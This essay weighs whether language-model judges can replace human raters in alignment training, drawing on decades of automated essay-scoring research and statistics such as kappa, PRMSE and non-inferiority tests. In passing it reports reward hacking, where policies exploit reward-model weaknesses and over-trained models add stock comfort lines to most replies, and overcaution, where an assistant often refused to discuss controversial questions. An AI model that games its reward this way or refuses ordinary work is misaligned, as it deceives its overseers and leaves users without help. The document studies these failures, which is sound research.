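# Can machine judges replace human raters in alignment training data?

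## Essay scoring, preference labels and what it means to replace a rater

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe, so developers add a later stage, alignment training, which pushes the model towards answers that people judge to be good. At first those judgments came from human raters, whom developers pay or train to read answers and record which is better. Human rating is slow and expensive, and other language models now do more and more of it. A program that scores or compares texts in place of a person is called a machine judge.

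Whether a machine judge can replace human raters is a question about measurement. Education researchers have studied a version of it since the 1960s, when the first programs for grading student essays appeared. Much of what they have learned about which kinds of evidence are reliable in automated essay scoring also applies to language models.

### How a judgment becomes training

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate its starting point with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. A human rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A record that one answer to a prompt was preferred to another is called a preference label. The preferred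 answer here was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities decided the rater's choice.

Developers collect many thousands of such labels and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, a score r for any answer to any prompt. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to labels like this:

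P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a 4 on an essay exam refers to a written description of a 4.

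The model in training, known as the policy, then answers many prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

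A machine judge can enter this chain in two places. It can supply the preference labels without changing the later steps, or it can score the policy's answers directly during training, with no separate reward model. In both cases, the labels or scores it contributes to another model's training are called AI feedback.

The best-known case of machine labelling comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless chatbot using 16 principles they had written and no human labels for harm. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its own answer under one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewrites. That model then produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model, the feedback model, received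 the conversation, a randomly drawn principle, and the two answers as options A and B. Under one principle, the feedback model had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label, so a 70% lean towards A was recorded as 0.7. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. They trained a single reward model on 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. So even the paper that made AI feedback famous replaced human raters only in the harmlessness comparisons. Human raters still judged helpfulness, and crowdworkers also compared the finished models.

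### Page's wager

Ellis Batten Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut and a former high-school English teacher, proposed in 1966 that computers could grade essays. He coined two terms in a passage that Perelman (2020) quotes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. A "trin" is the intrinsic quality of interest, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can count that ought to approximate it, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. *Approaches to the Computerized Assessment of Free Text Responses* reports that Page's system also used essay length as a prox for fluency and variation in word length as a prox for diction.

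Early computer grading worked better than most people would have guessed. Page's 1967 *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described a trial with 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers had judged each essay independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features, including commas, prepositions, spelling errors and average word length. A regression then weighted these features to best predict the teachers' ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at .71, where 1 would be perfect. Variation in word length alone correlated with them at .53.

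Page then took weights from one set of 138 essays, applied them to 138 essays by other students, and published a table titled "Which one is the computer?" It showed the correlations among five unnamed judges, four of them teachers and one the computer. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and readers could not identify the computer from them.

The table shows that the program ranked essays about as a teacher would, but not that it ranked them on the same qualities. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored order and sequence. Reversing the paragraphs of a good essay would destroy its argument but hardly change its score, because the number of commas and the average word length would stay the same.

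Perelman, a longstanding critic of machine scoring, compares the problem to judging people by their bookshelves. Someone with a large library at home is probably well read. But anyone can buy books by the foot, and once people know that visitors judge them by their shelves, the shelves stop being good evidence. Likewise, a proxy can accompany a quality in every essay collected so far and still be independent of it.

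Later systems kept Page's basic method but used more elaborate features. E-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) brought into commercial use in 1999, computes a weighted sum of such features. In *Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng trace the field from hand-built rules to machine learning on graded essays, and then to neural networks that learn their own features from the text. In 2024 they also gave ChatGPT a scoring guide, with few or no graded examples, and found it considerably worse than systems trained on graded essays. The models they tested are now long out of date, but the approach has become common, and it changes what can be concluded from agreement with human raters. Page's program learned its weights from teachers' ratings, so it was fitted to agree with teachers. A language model working from a written rubric, like the feedback model in Constitutional AI, has not been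 fitted to the raters it replaces, so any agreement with them is a finding about the model and the rubric. When the model and the raters disagree, either may have misread the rubric.

### Reliability, validity and the two ways a score goes wrong

Reliability is how consistently a text gets the same score from different raters, or from the same rater at different times. Page measured it in a further study, in which eight English teachers independently rated each of 256 essays on five traits. The pooled ratings had a reliability of .85 for mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like) but only .72 for creativity. His 30 counts predicted the pooled creativity ratings about as well as the pooled mechanics ratings. After a statistical correction for the teachers' inconsistency, the estimate of how well the counts predicted creativity rose to .78, tied for the highest of the five traits. Page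 concluded that the problem with scoring creativity was in the human ratings, not the machine.

The correction estimates how well the program would predict a perfectly reliable set of human judgments. Testing specialists call such a judgment the true score, meaning the average a text would get from very many raters of the same kind. Despite its name, a true score can be wrong. If all those raters mistake long words for originality, their average will reflect that error, and adding more of the same raters won't reveal it.

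Page wanted to measure creativity, which is the construct, or the quality that a score should reflect. Validity concerns whether the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that construct and acting on it. The psychologist Messick names two threats to validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which states a view that now dominates educational testing. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the measure is too narrow to cover the whole construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the score varies with something outside the construct.

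A single essay can show both. The scoring guide for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for admission to graduate school, reserves its top mark for essays with an insightful position, compelling reasons, a logical order and fluent, correct English. A program that counts words and errors measures the quality of the English fairly well but barely measures the rest, which is underrepresentation. If it also gives an essay a higher mark for padding, that's irrelevant variance. Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of Page's program tuned on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing exam, noted research showing that human raters tend to score longer essays higher. A program fitted to their ratings will also give longer essays higher scores.

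The same applies to chatbots. Suppose the construct is helpfulness, and a judge compares two answers to a medical question. If it scores tone and layout but can't detect a wrong dose, its labels underrepresent helpfulness. If it favours whichever answer opens with a compliment, its labels carry irrelevant variance. It isn't always obvious whether a quality belongs to the construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematics, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, politeness is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct but arguably part of whether it is helpful.

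Human preference labels have failed on these terms too. Bai and colleagues report that in Anthropic's earlier work crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The developers wanted a model that would engage and explain its objections, so for the 2022 comparisons they told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. A machine judge that agreed closely with the earlier labels would have reproduced the mistake, while one that followed the new instruction would have looked inaccurate against them.

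### Validity belongs to a use

Messick argued that validity applies to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, so he rejected the common question of whether a test "is valid". The same objection applies to asking whether a machine judge is valid. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a working method, which is to write down every claim between the raw response and the decision and then check each one. More ambitious claims need more support. Support for an interpretation ("this score reflects writing ability") isn't enough to support a use ("so let it decide who graduates"), because a use also has consequences, and bad enough consequences can justify rejecting it.

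Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what scores mean and whether to use them are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. Shepard (2016) holds the broader view of validity, in which particular uses should shape validation research. For anyone deciding about a machine judge, the dispute is mostly about terminology, because Cizek also expects the use to be defended, but separately from the meaning of the scores.

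We therefore can't say whether a machine can replace human raters until we specify what the raters were doing. The term "rater" covers at least four jobs.

The mildest form of replacement uses the machine as a second rater. A person and the machine both score every text, and a large gap between their scores sends the text to another person. Testing programmes have long used e-rater and its rivals this way. A machine error mostly costs money, because a person has also read the text. The arrangement protects against errors that the person and the machine don't share. If both reward padding, it produces no gap between their scores, and the text doesn't go to another person.

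A sole labeller has no such backstop, so the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. If a judge mislabels one pair in ten at random, and people would prefer answer A with probability p, the judge's labels favour A with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A 70% preference shrinks to 66%, but every majority preference stays above one half, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. If the same one in ten errors all fall on pairs where the better answer is the shorter one, the reward model learns to favour longer answers. Agreement with human raters is 90% in both cases, so the agreement rate can't distinguish the two judges.

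Some developers have the machine label the easy pairs and pass the hard ones to people. This works only if the machine is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, because no person will see its confident errors. Constitutional AI reports that letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing made larger models markedly more accurate on a set of 438 test comparisons. But it also pushed the stated probabilities close to 0 or 1 regardless of the pair's difficulty, which made them less useful for deciding which pairs to send to people. The researchers had to limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training on them.

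The most demanding job is live reward, in which the machine's scores steer the policy as it trains. Evidence for this use has to cover answers that training hasn't produced yet when the study is run. A reward model fitted to machine labels does this job even if the machine judge never does. Good labels on existing answers are therefore some evidence about the reward model, but they don't establish how it will score the answers produced later in training.

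### How far the essay comparison reaches

The comparison with essay scoring holds up well for the first three of these jobs. Both fields replace an expensive judgment with a cheap score, and both check that score against human raters who are known to disagree among themselves. The two threats to validity apply unchanged in both fields, as do most of the study designs.

Some differences between scoring essays and judging chatbot answers are matters of degree. An essay program typically scores many writers answering one question, and the most widely used research collection has up to 3,000 essays on a single topic. Li and Ng note that systems trained this way often perform considerably worse on a new topic. A judge of chatbot answers gets a new topic with almost every pair, and both answers may come from the same model, as they did in Constitutional AI. Success at sorting strong students from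 weak ones is therefore little evidence that a program can detect small differences between similar texts on many subjects.

The comparison with essay scoring fails for live reward, because a policy gets far more feedback than a student does. A student receives a score or two weeks after an exam and may never learn what earned it. Coaching schools can work out some of what the scorer rewards and teach it, but slowly and from limited evidence. Bai and colleagues trained their policies on a pool of about 1.28 million prompts, roughly four times the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and every score influenced the policy's next answers. Training can find a quirk that one student in a thousand might stumble upon, and the policy can then repeat it everywhere. Over-trained versions of the Constitutional AI models came to include stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared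 for" in their replies to most hostile prompts. A rater might accept any one such reply as kind, if a little excessive. The fault shows only across many replies, so a study that checks labels pair by pair isn't designed to detect it.

Unlike an exam board, a developer can test how replacing human raters changes the final result. It can train the same starting model on human labels and on machine labels, then have people judge both versions. An exam board can't run this test because nobody can school the same child twice, once under human graders and once under a machine, and compare the two adults.

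## Studies of agreement between machine and human scores

Training a model twice to compare two sources of labels is expensive, so most researchers start by having a machine score texts that people have already scored and measuring how closely the scores match. Nearly every claim that a machine can replace a rater begins with such a study.

### Counting matches

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two scorers give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it is inflated by matches that happen by chance. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one, and a human rater and a machine judge each choose the new model's answer 90% of the time. Even if their choices were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs of answers.

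Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each scorer kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two scorers above agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17. Agreement of 70% is stronger evidence if the labels are balanced, so that each option wins half the time, because chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is 0.40.

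Kappa treats all mismatches alike. That suits a choice between A and B, but on an essay scale a 4 against a 5 is a quibble and a 1 against a 6 is a disaster. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) therefore weights each mismatch by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the share of texts that the machine scores i and the person scores j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. One three-point gap counts as much as nine one-point gaps.

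### The .70 rule

In 2012 the testing researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed limits that became standard in essay scoring. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists them. QWK or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least .70 and should fall less than .10 below the agreement between two human raters. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average machine and human scores divided by the standard deviation, should be below .15.

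The .70 threshold is based on the square of the correlation. At .70, the machine's scores account for .49, or about half, of the variance in the human scores, but this doesn't explain why half is enough. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". For their low-stakes science questions, they used an older scale that counts .61 to .80 as good, so a machine with a kappa of .65 would be good on that scale but miss the .70 threshold.

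The second limit is more informative because it accounts for disagreement between the raters. If two people agree at .80 and a person and the machine agree at .60, the drop is .20 and the machine fails. The third limit detects a machine that scores too harshly or too generously overall, but not one that scores some writers too harshly and others too generously. Detecting that requires an audit of severity.

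### The 2012 contest and its critics

The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which combined an open programming contest with a study of scoring engines from nine vendors. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, analysed the vendors' results with Ben Hamner. The study used 22,029 responses to eight exam questions from six US states. Vendors could tune their engines on 60% of the responses, and the final test used 4,343 others. The paper concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and the university's press release described "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Shermis was a little more cautious in *State-Of-The-Art Automated Essay Scoring* (2014), where he wrote that the engines did well on five of seven measures and came close to human raters on the other two, and that high-stakes use would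 need further validity studies.

The fullest criticism is Perelman's (2024) *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*. He objected first to the texts. Responses to five of the eight questions averaged between 99 and 173 words, and the versions that the engines scored had no paragraph breaks. Four questions tested reading rather than writing. One asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and its scoring notes listed the obstacles. Perelman thought that even he, whose only programming class was in 1967, could write a keyword counter that would score the answers well. One of the project's senior managers told him that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer essays, and that the states classify these pieces as essays. That explains the sample, but if machines and humans agree when scoring a list of facts,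 that is still poor evidence that they would agree when scoring an argument.

Perelman's more technical objection is that the readers and the engines were compared with different things. The study measured human reliability by comparing two readers with each other, but it compared each engine with the "resolved score", the final mark that the exam's rules derived from the two readers' marks. According to him, the resolved score on four of the eight questions was the higher of the two marks. The published rules did not mention this for two of the four, and he inferred it from the training data. On all four questions, the resolved score averaged higher than either reader's marks, which fits his account. An engine trained on resolved scores can learn to round up in borderline cases, whereas a reader is just trying to give the right mark.

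Even a fairer rule helps the engine. On three other questions the resolved score was mostly the sum of the two readers' marks. Some of each reader's error cancels in a sum, so any competent scorer will correlate better with the sum than with a single reader. If two readers correlate at r, a third reader of the same quality should correlate with their sum at r × √(2 / (1 + r)). Applying this to the correlations in Perelman's tables gives a rough idea of how a third reader would have done:

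| Question | Two readers with each other | Third reader with the sum (calculated) | Median engine with the resolved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .78 | .80 |
| 7 | .72 | .78 | .78 |
| 8 | .61 | .68 | .70 |

After the correction, the engines' apparent lead shrinks from between .06 and .09 to .02 or less. Perelman was right that the comparison favored the engines, but on these questions the typical engine is still level with a human reader.

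On question 2, a traditional argumentative essay, the engines did worse. Only the first reader's mark counted there, so the second reader and the engines were both compared with it. For ideas, organisation and style, the second reader reached a QWK of .80, while the engines ranged from .62 to .74. The second reader also beat every engine on grammar and spelling.

Across the study, 28 of the engines' 81 QWK values fell below .70, compared with one of nine for the readers. On long scales, QWK could also be high even when exact agreement was low. On question 7, scored from 0 to 24, the median engine matched the resolved score exactly on only 12% of responses, yet its QWK was .77.

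The paper made 405 comparisons (nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures) but reported no significance tests, so nobody can tell how many of the engines' individual wins were luck. Perelman cites a press report in which Shermis said that major vendors had made leaving out these tests a condition.

### Language models as essay markers

The ASAP engines had learned from thousands of marked essays, whereas language models can mark an essay from written instructions alone. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Most agreement figures fell between .30 and .80, but QWK ranged from −.10 to .97.

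The researchers decided against calculating an average because the studies used different measures, and some reported only their best result while others reported an average or a range. Small changes in the instructions also affected agreement a great deal, so no single figure describes how well language models agree with teachers. In one study, adding example essays to the instructions raised ChatGPT's agreement from .14 to .53 and that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, from −.10 to .32.

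Agreement tended to be higher on standard collections such as ASAP than on ordinary classroom writing. One possible reason is that many ASAP essays and their human scores have been public since 2012, so language models may have been trained on them. Most of the 65 studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now far behind the best models.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested GPT and Llama models up to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, without tuning them for essay scoring, and found relatively weak agreement with human marks. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with small language errors lower. The models may penalize small errors too heavily, or the human raters may give too much credit for length. Agreement figures can't show which, because they treat the human mark as correct.

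The most useful recent study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), compares machine marking across different kinds of work. Five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked exam answers, short essays and scientific plots. The researchers measured how far the models' marks were from human marks. They separately measured how closely the models' ranking of the work matched the human ranking, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order.

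On 771 university exam answers, the models graded without a solution to consult, and their rank correlations with the human markers were .61 to .69. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, the correlations were .72 to .85 without the official solution and .82 to .89 with it. Earlier language models, not students, wrote all these answers, so results in a real classroom could well be lower. On plots made mostly for a student laboratory course, the three models that could read images had correlations of .84 to .91.

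When the researchers gave the models a deliberately false solution to the school and textbook questions, the average error of the models' combined marks rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%. In five cases, all the models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged fully correct. Agreement on this kind of task therefore depends partly on whether the models are given a correct solution.

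The results for essays were quite different, with no model's ranking correlating reliably with the markers' average. Five experienced markers had graded each of 55 scripts, and each script contained five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Without a marking scheme, the models' combined marks were off by 13.4 points out of 100. When the researchers showed the models marked examples, this error fell to 3.2 points, less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the rank correlation was only .03, which suggests the models had learned roughly what marks essays on this course receive without learning to tell which essays deserved higher marks.

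The human markers hardly agreed more with one another than with the models. The average rank correlation between two markers was .05, so there was almost no shared human ranking for the models to reproduce.

### Agreement on preference labels

The best-known agreement figure in alignment comes from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for testing chatbots. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's judgments of the answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The figure gave many developers a reason to use machine judges, though that version of GPT-4 is now years out of date.

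More recently, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging figure in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained version. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs, with 45 minutes allotted for each judgment. A majority vote of three leading models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, had a kappa of .297 with the experts' consensus.

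With balanced labels, that would correspond to about 65% agreement. But the experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, so a judge that always chose that model would match 70% of them and have a kappa of zero. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 pairs. Three people choosing at random, each with a 70% chance of picking the trained model, would be unanimous on about 37. Tied scores may have lowered the real count, but these experts don't seem to be a reliable standard for evaluating a machine.

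Goel and colleagues argue that the machine verdicts are noisy for a single pair but useful in aggregate. That is reasonable if the errors are mostly random, but aggregating verdicts would not remove a shared bias toward elaborate plans.

### How noisy raters limit agreement

If people often disagree, even an excellent judge will often disagree with any one of them. Take balanced preference labels on which two human raters agree 70% of the time, the case with a kappa of 0.40. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that each rater picks it with probability a, and that the raters err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

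a² + (1 − a)² = 0.70

The solution is a = 0.816, so each rater is right 81.6% of the time. A perfect judge always picks the better answer, so it agrees with a rater exactly when the rater is right, which is 81.6% of the time. The other 18.4% of its labels would look like mistakes because the rater was wrong.

On these assumptions, a judge exactly as accurate as one rater would reach 70% agreement, and a judge with 80% agreement would be correct about 97% of the time. Going from one rater's accuracy to perfect accuracy would raise agreement by less than 12 points. If human agreement on MT-Bench is taken as 80%, a perfect judge would reach about 89%, and a judge that scored 80% would be about as accurate as one person.

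The perfect judge's kappa with a single rater is 0.63, the square root of the raters' own 0.40. Testing specialists use the same relationship for scores on any scale. They treat each human rating H as the true score T, the average over very many raters, plus that rater's error. If M is the machine's score, and H1 and H2 come from two raters, then

correlation(M, T) = correlation(M, H) / √correlation(H1, H2)

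This can reverse the result of the .70 rule. A machine that correlates at .60 with raters who correlate with each other at .50 has an estimated correlation of .85 with the true score. For a machine that correlates at .70 with raters who correlate with each other at .90, the estimate is only .74. The machine that fails the rule therefore follows the true scores more closely than the one that passes.

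The correction breaks down for the physics essays. If the correlation between two markers is .05, a judge that knew the true scores would still correlate at only about .47 with the average of five markers. But Yeadon and colleagues give a 95% interval for the markers' correlation that runs from −.21 to .31, so the markers' scores may contain no stable ranking of the essays. No formula can determine whether the models' near-zero results come from poor judgment or from the lack of such a ranking.

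### PRMSE

Correlation ignores a constant error. A machine that takes two points off every essay correlates with the true scores just as well as one that doesn't. Researchers at ETS, the testing company behind e-rater, therefore proposed the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

The top of the fraction is the machine's average squared error in predicting the true score. The bottom is the error from giving every text the average mark. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the machine does no better than the average mark, and a negative value means it does worse.

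Nobody can observe T, but two human ratings of the same text are enough to estimate the variance of the raters' errors. Subtracting that variance from the average squared gap between machine and human scores gives the numerator of the fraction. This estimate isn't possible with only one human rating per text, so a developer who saves money by buying a single label for each pair can't check the machine properly.

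Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a QWK of .86 and a standardised mean difference of .01, both excellent, but a PRMSE of only .25. They don't explain the gap. If both statistics described the same scores, a QWK of .86 with matching averages would put PRMSE at .43 or above, even with the worst possible mismatch in spread. The remaining gap probably comes from estimation. PRMSE may have relied on a small set of texts with two ratings, or one statistic may have used rounded scores and the other unrounded ones. The example is a good reason to check other measures when QWK is high, but it doesn't justify trusting a single PRMSE value instead.

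The same researchers also tested how low PRMSE could go before using the machine's scores did harm. They took one writing question from an English test for schoolchildren, on which the machine's PRMSE was .986, and added random noise to the machine's scores. On a shortened test of 16 questions, the share of pupils placed at the same proficiency level as under human scoring fell from 98.8% to 90.0% as PRMSE dropped to .46. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of .70, and want additional evidence for anything between .70 and about .95.

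That question carried less than 9% of the marks on the shortened test, so the other questions limited the effect of the machine's errors on the total score. When a machine alone labels preference pairs, there are no human scores to reduce the effect of its errors.

### When the judge and the raters make the same mistakes

The ceiling of 81.6% assumed that raters err independently. Suppose instead that one pair in ten misleads every human rater, for example because the wrong answer is worded confidently and the right one hesitantly. On the other pairs, the raters err independently and are right 78.9% of the time. Two raters would still agree on 70% of all pairs.

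A judge that is always correct would disagree with the raters on every lure and agree with any one rater on only 71% of pairs. A judge that makes the same errors as the raters on the lures, which are a tenth of all pairs, but is otherwise correct would agree with a rater on 81%. The worse judge would therefore score ten points higher in an agreement study.

Correcting for rater noise doesn't help, because the lures also distort the true score. The second judge would score better on PRMSE by repeating the raters' mistake.

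Very high agreement can sometimes show that a machine shares the raters' mistakes or habits. If two people agree 70% of the time and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge would agree with each of them only 81.6% of the time. A machine that agrees with each of them 85% of the time must therefore share some of their mistakes or habits. Agreement below that ceiling doesn't show whether it does. Finding out whether surface cues influenced the human labels in MT-Bench, for example, takes experiments that change the answers.

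## Tests that compare the machine with a held-out human rater

Matching human labels 77% of the time would be very poor for a machine judge that spots spelling mistakes, but might be impressive for one that judges jokes. To decide whether to use a machine judge, a developer needs to know how often another person would match the same labels and how far below that rate the machine can acceptably fall. Since 2025, researchers have designed several tests that answer both questions by putting the machine in place of a human rater.

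### A panel of three raters

Suppose raters A, B and C each pick the better answer in the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 60 pairs. On the other 40, one rater stands alone against the other two. A machine judge then labels the same pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Machine sides with the majority | Machine sides against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| A stands alone | 20 | 15 | 5 |
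| B stands alone | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| C stands alone | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The machine agrees with individual human raters on 71% of pairs, slightly below the 73% average agreement between two human raters. It matches the majority label on 77 pairs, but that result isn't directly comparable with the humans' 73% because it measures agreement with a combined label rather than with one other person. The 2012 essay-scoring contest had the same problem.

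*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) has the same mismatch. It correlates a machine judge with the average of three raters but correlates the raters with each other in pairs, then treats the pairwise figure as a practical ceiling for the judge. A good judge could exceed that ceiling, because the average is an easier target than a single rater. Even with that advantage, this judge's correlations were only .17 and .16 on two of the three tasks.

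The remedy is to hold out one rater, then score both that person and the machine against the raters who remain.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) built a yes-or-no decision on this idea in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, where "annotator" means a rater. If we hold out A from the panel above, the machine's score on each pair is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same answer as the machine, and A's score is the share who agreed with A. When B and C disagree, the machine and A each score one half and tie. So the machine beats A only on the 15 pairs where it agreed with B and C against A, and A beats the machine only on the 12 pairs where all three people agreed and the machine didn't. The other 73 pairs are ties.

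The next step is a non-inferiority test, which starts by assuming that the machine is worse than the human by at least some margin. The machine passes only if the data rule that out, so too little data leads to failure. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference and looks for evidence of one. A developer who tried the machine on ten pairs would rarely find any, and could then announce that machine and human were "not significantly different".

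Calderon and colleagues call the margin ε and justify it by cost, since a machine that is slightly worse but far cheaper may still be the better choice. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the share of pairs that the human wins minus the share that the machine wins, s is the standard deviation of the results on single pairs, and n is the number of pairs. For A, d is 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03. The same calculation for B and C gives these p-values:

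| Held-out rater | Machine wins | Rater wins | p at ε = 0.10 | p at ε = 0.15 | p at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | .007 | under .001 | under .001 |
| B | 10 | 12 | .046 | .003 | under .001 |
| C | 4 | 12 | .31 | .039 | .001 |

Running three tests makes it more likely that the machine wins at least one by chance, so the procedure applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which requires smaller p-values. Finally, the machine must win against at least half of the raters.

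At ε = 0.10, the p-values for A and B are both below the conventional .05, so without a correction the machine would beat two of the three raters and pass. With the correction, the smallest p-value must be below about .009 and the next below about .018, so the machine beats only A and fails. At ε = 0.15 it beats two raters and passes, and at 0.20 it beats all three.

The result in this case depends on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues used 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts, because experts cost more to hire. With the same labels, the machine would fail if A, B and C were crowdworkers and pass if they were doctors. Setting ε this way makes sense for budgeting, but it tolerates the most error on expert tasks, where mistakes are likely to matter most.

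They applied the test to ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the best-known agreement figure for machine judges. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items there but didn't win against any of the three experts, even with ε at 0.20. But this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because the sample had only 120 comparisons with about two experts each, so a held-out expert was usually compared with just one other person.

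Results also differed between qualities within one dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular. A developer who wants labels for several qualities should therefore test the model on each one separately.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels like these, a judge gets the best possible result by always predicting the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

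### Swapping one label in the panel

Another way to test a replacement is to put the machine's labels into the panel and see whether the panel agrees as well as before. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) ran what they call a Statistical Turing Test. They replaced each rater in turn with GPT-4o mini, recalculated alpha on resampled items, and tested whether it stayed within a margin above or below the human panel's alpha. They based the margin on the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people. The model passed on film ratings, where alpha was .199 for both the human and the mixed panels. It failed on the truthfulness of politicians' statements about COVID-19,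 although the two alphas were almost the same, at .098 and .100.

That failure probably reflects the test more than the model. The truthfulness panel had 43 people, so replacing one of them barely changed alpha. Even random labels lowered it only to .090. The margin was .034, about four times the drop caused by random labels, and it varied widely between runs. Random labels came closer to passing (p = .09) than the model did (p = .16), so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could judge truthfulness.

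*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) addresses two further problems. First, both earlier tests need the same people to label every item, but preference data often comes from a large pool of people who each label a few pairs. Second, a test for equivalence in both directions can fail a machine for making the panel more consistent, a change most developers would welcome.

AltRA-Test starts by drawing items at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set. For each item it draws three human labels and replaces one of them with the machine's label. It then calculates alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel. The non-inferiority margin for a panel of three is

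margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the human panel has an alpha of .60, the mixed panel may fall to .56. A machine passed if the fall was smaller than the margin in at least 95% of 300 repetitions of the procedure.

If each option wins half the time, the panel of A, B and C has a human alpha of about .47 and a mixed alpha of about .44. The drop of .03 is within the margin of .05, but with only 100 pairs its standard error is about .06. The drop would therefore exceed the margin in many of the repetitions, and the machine would fail. It might pass with a few thousand pairs.

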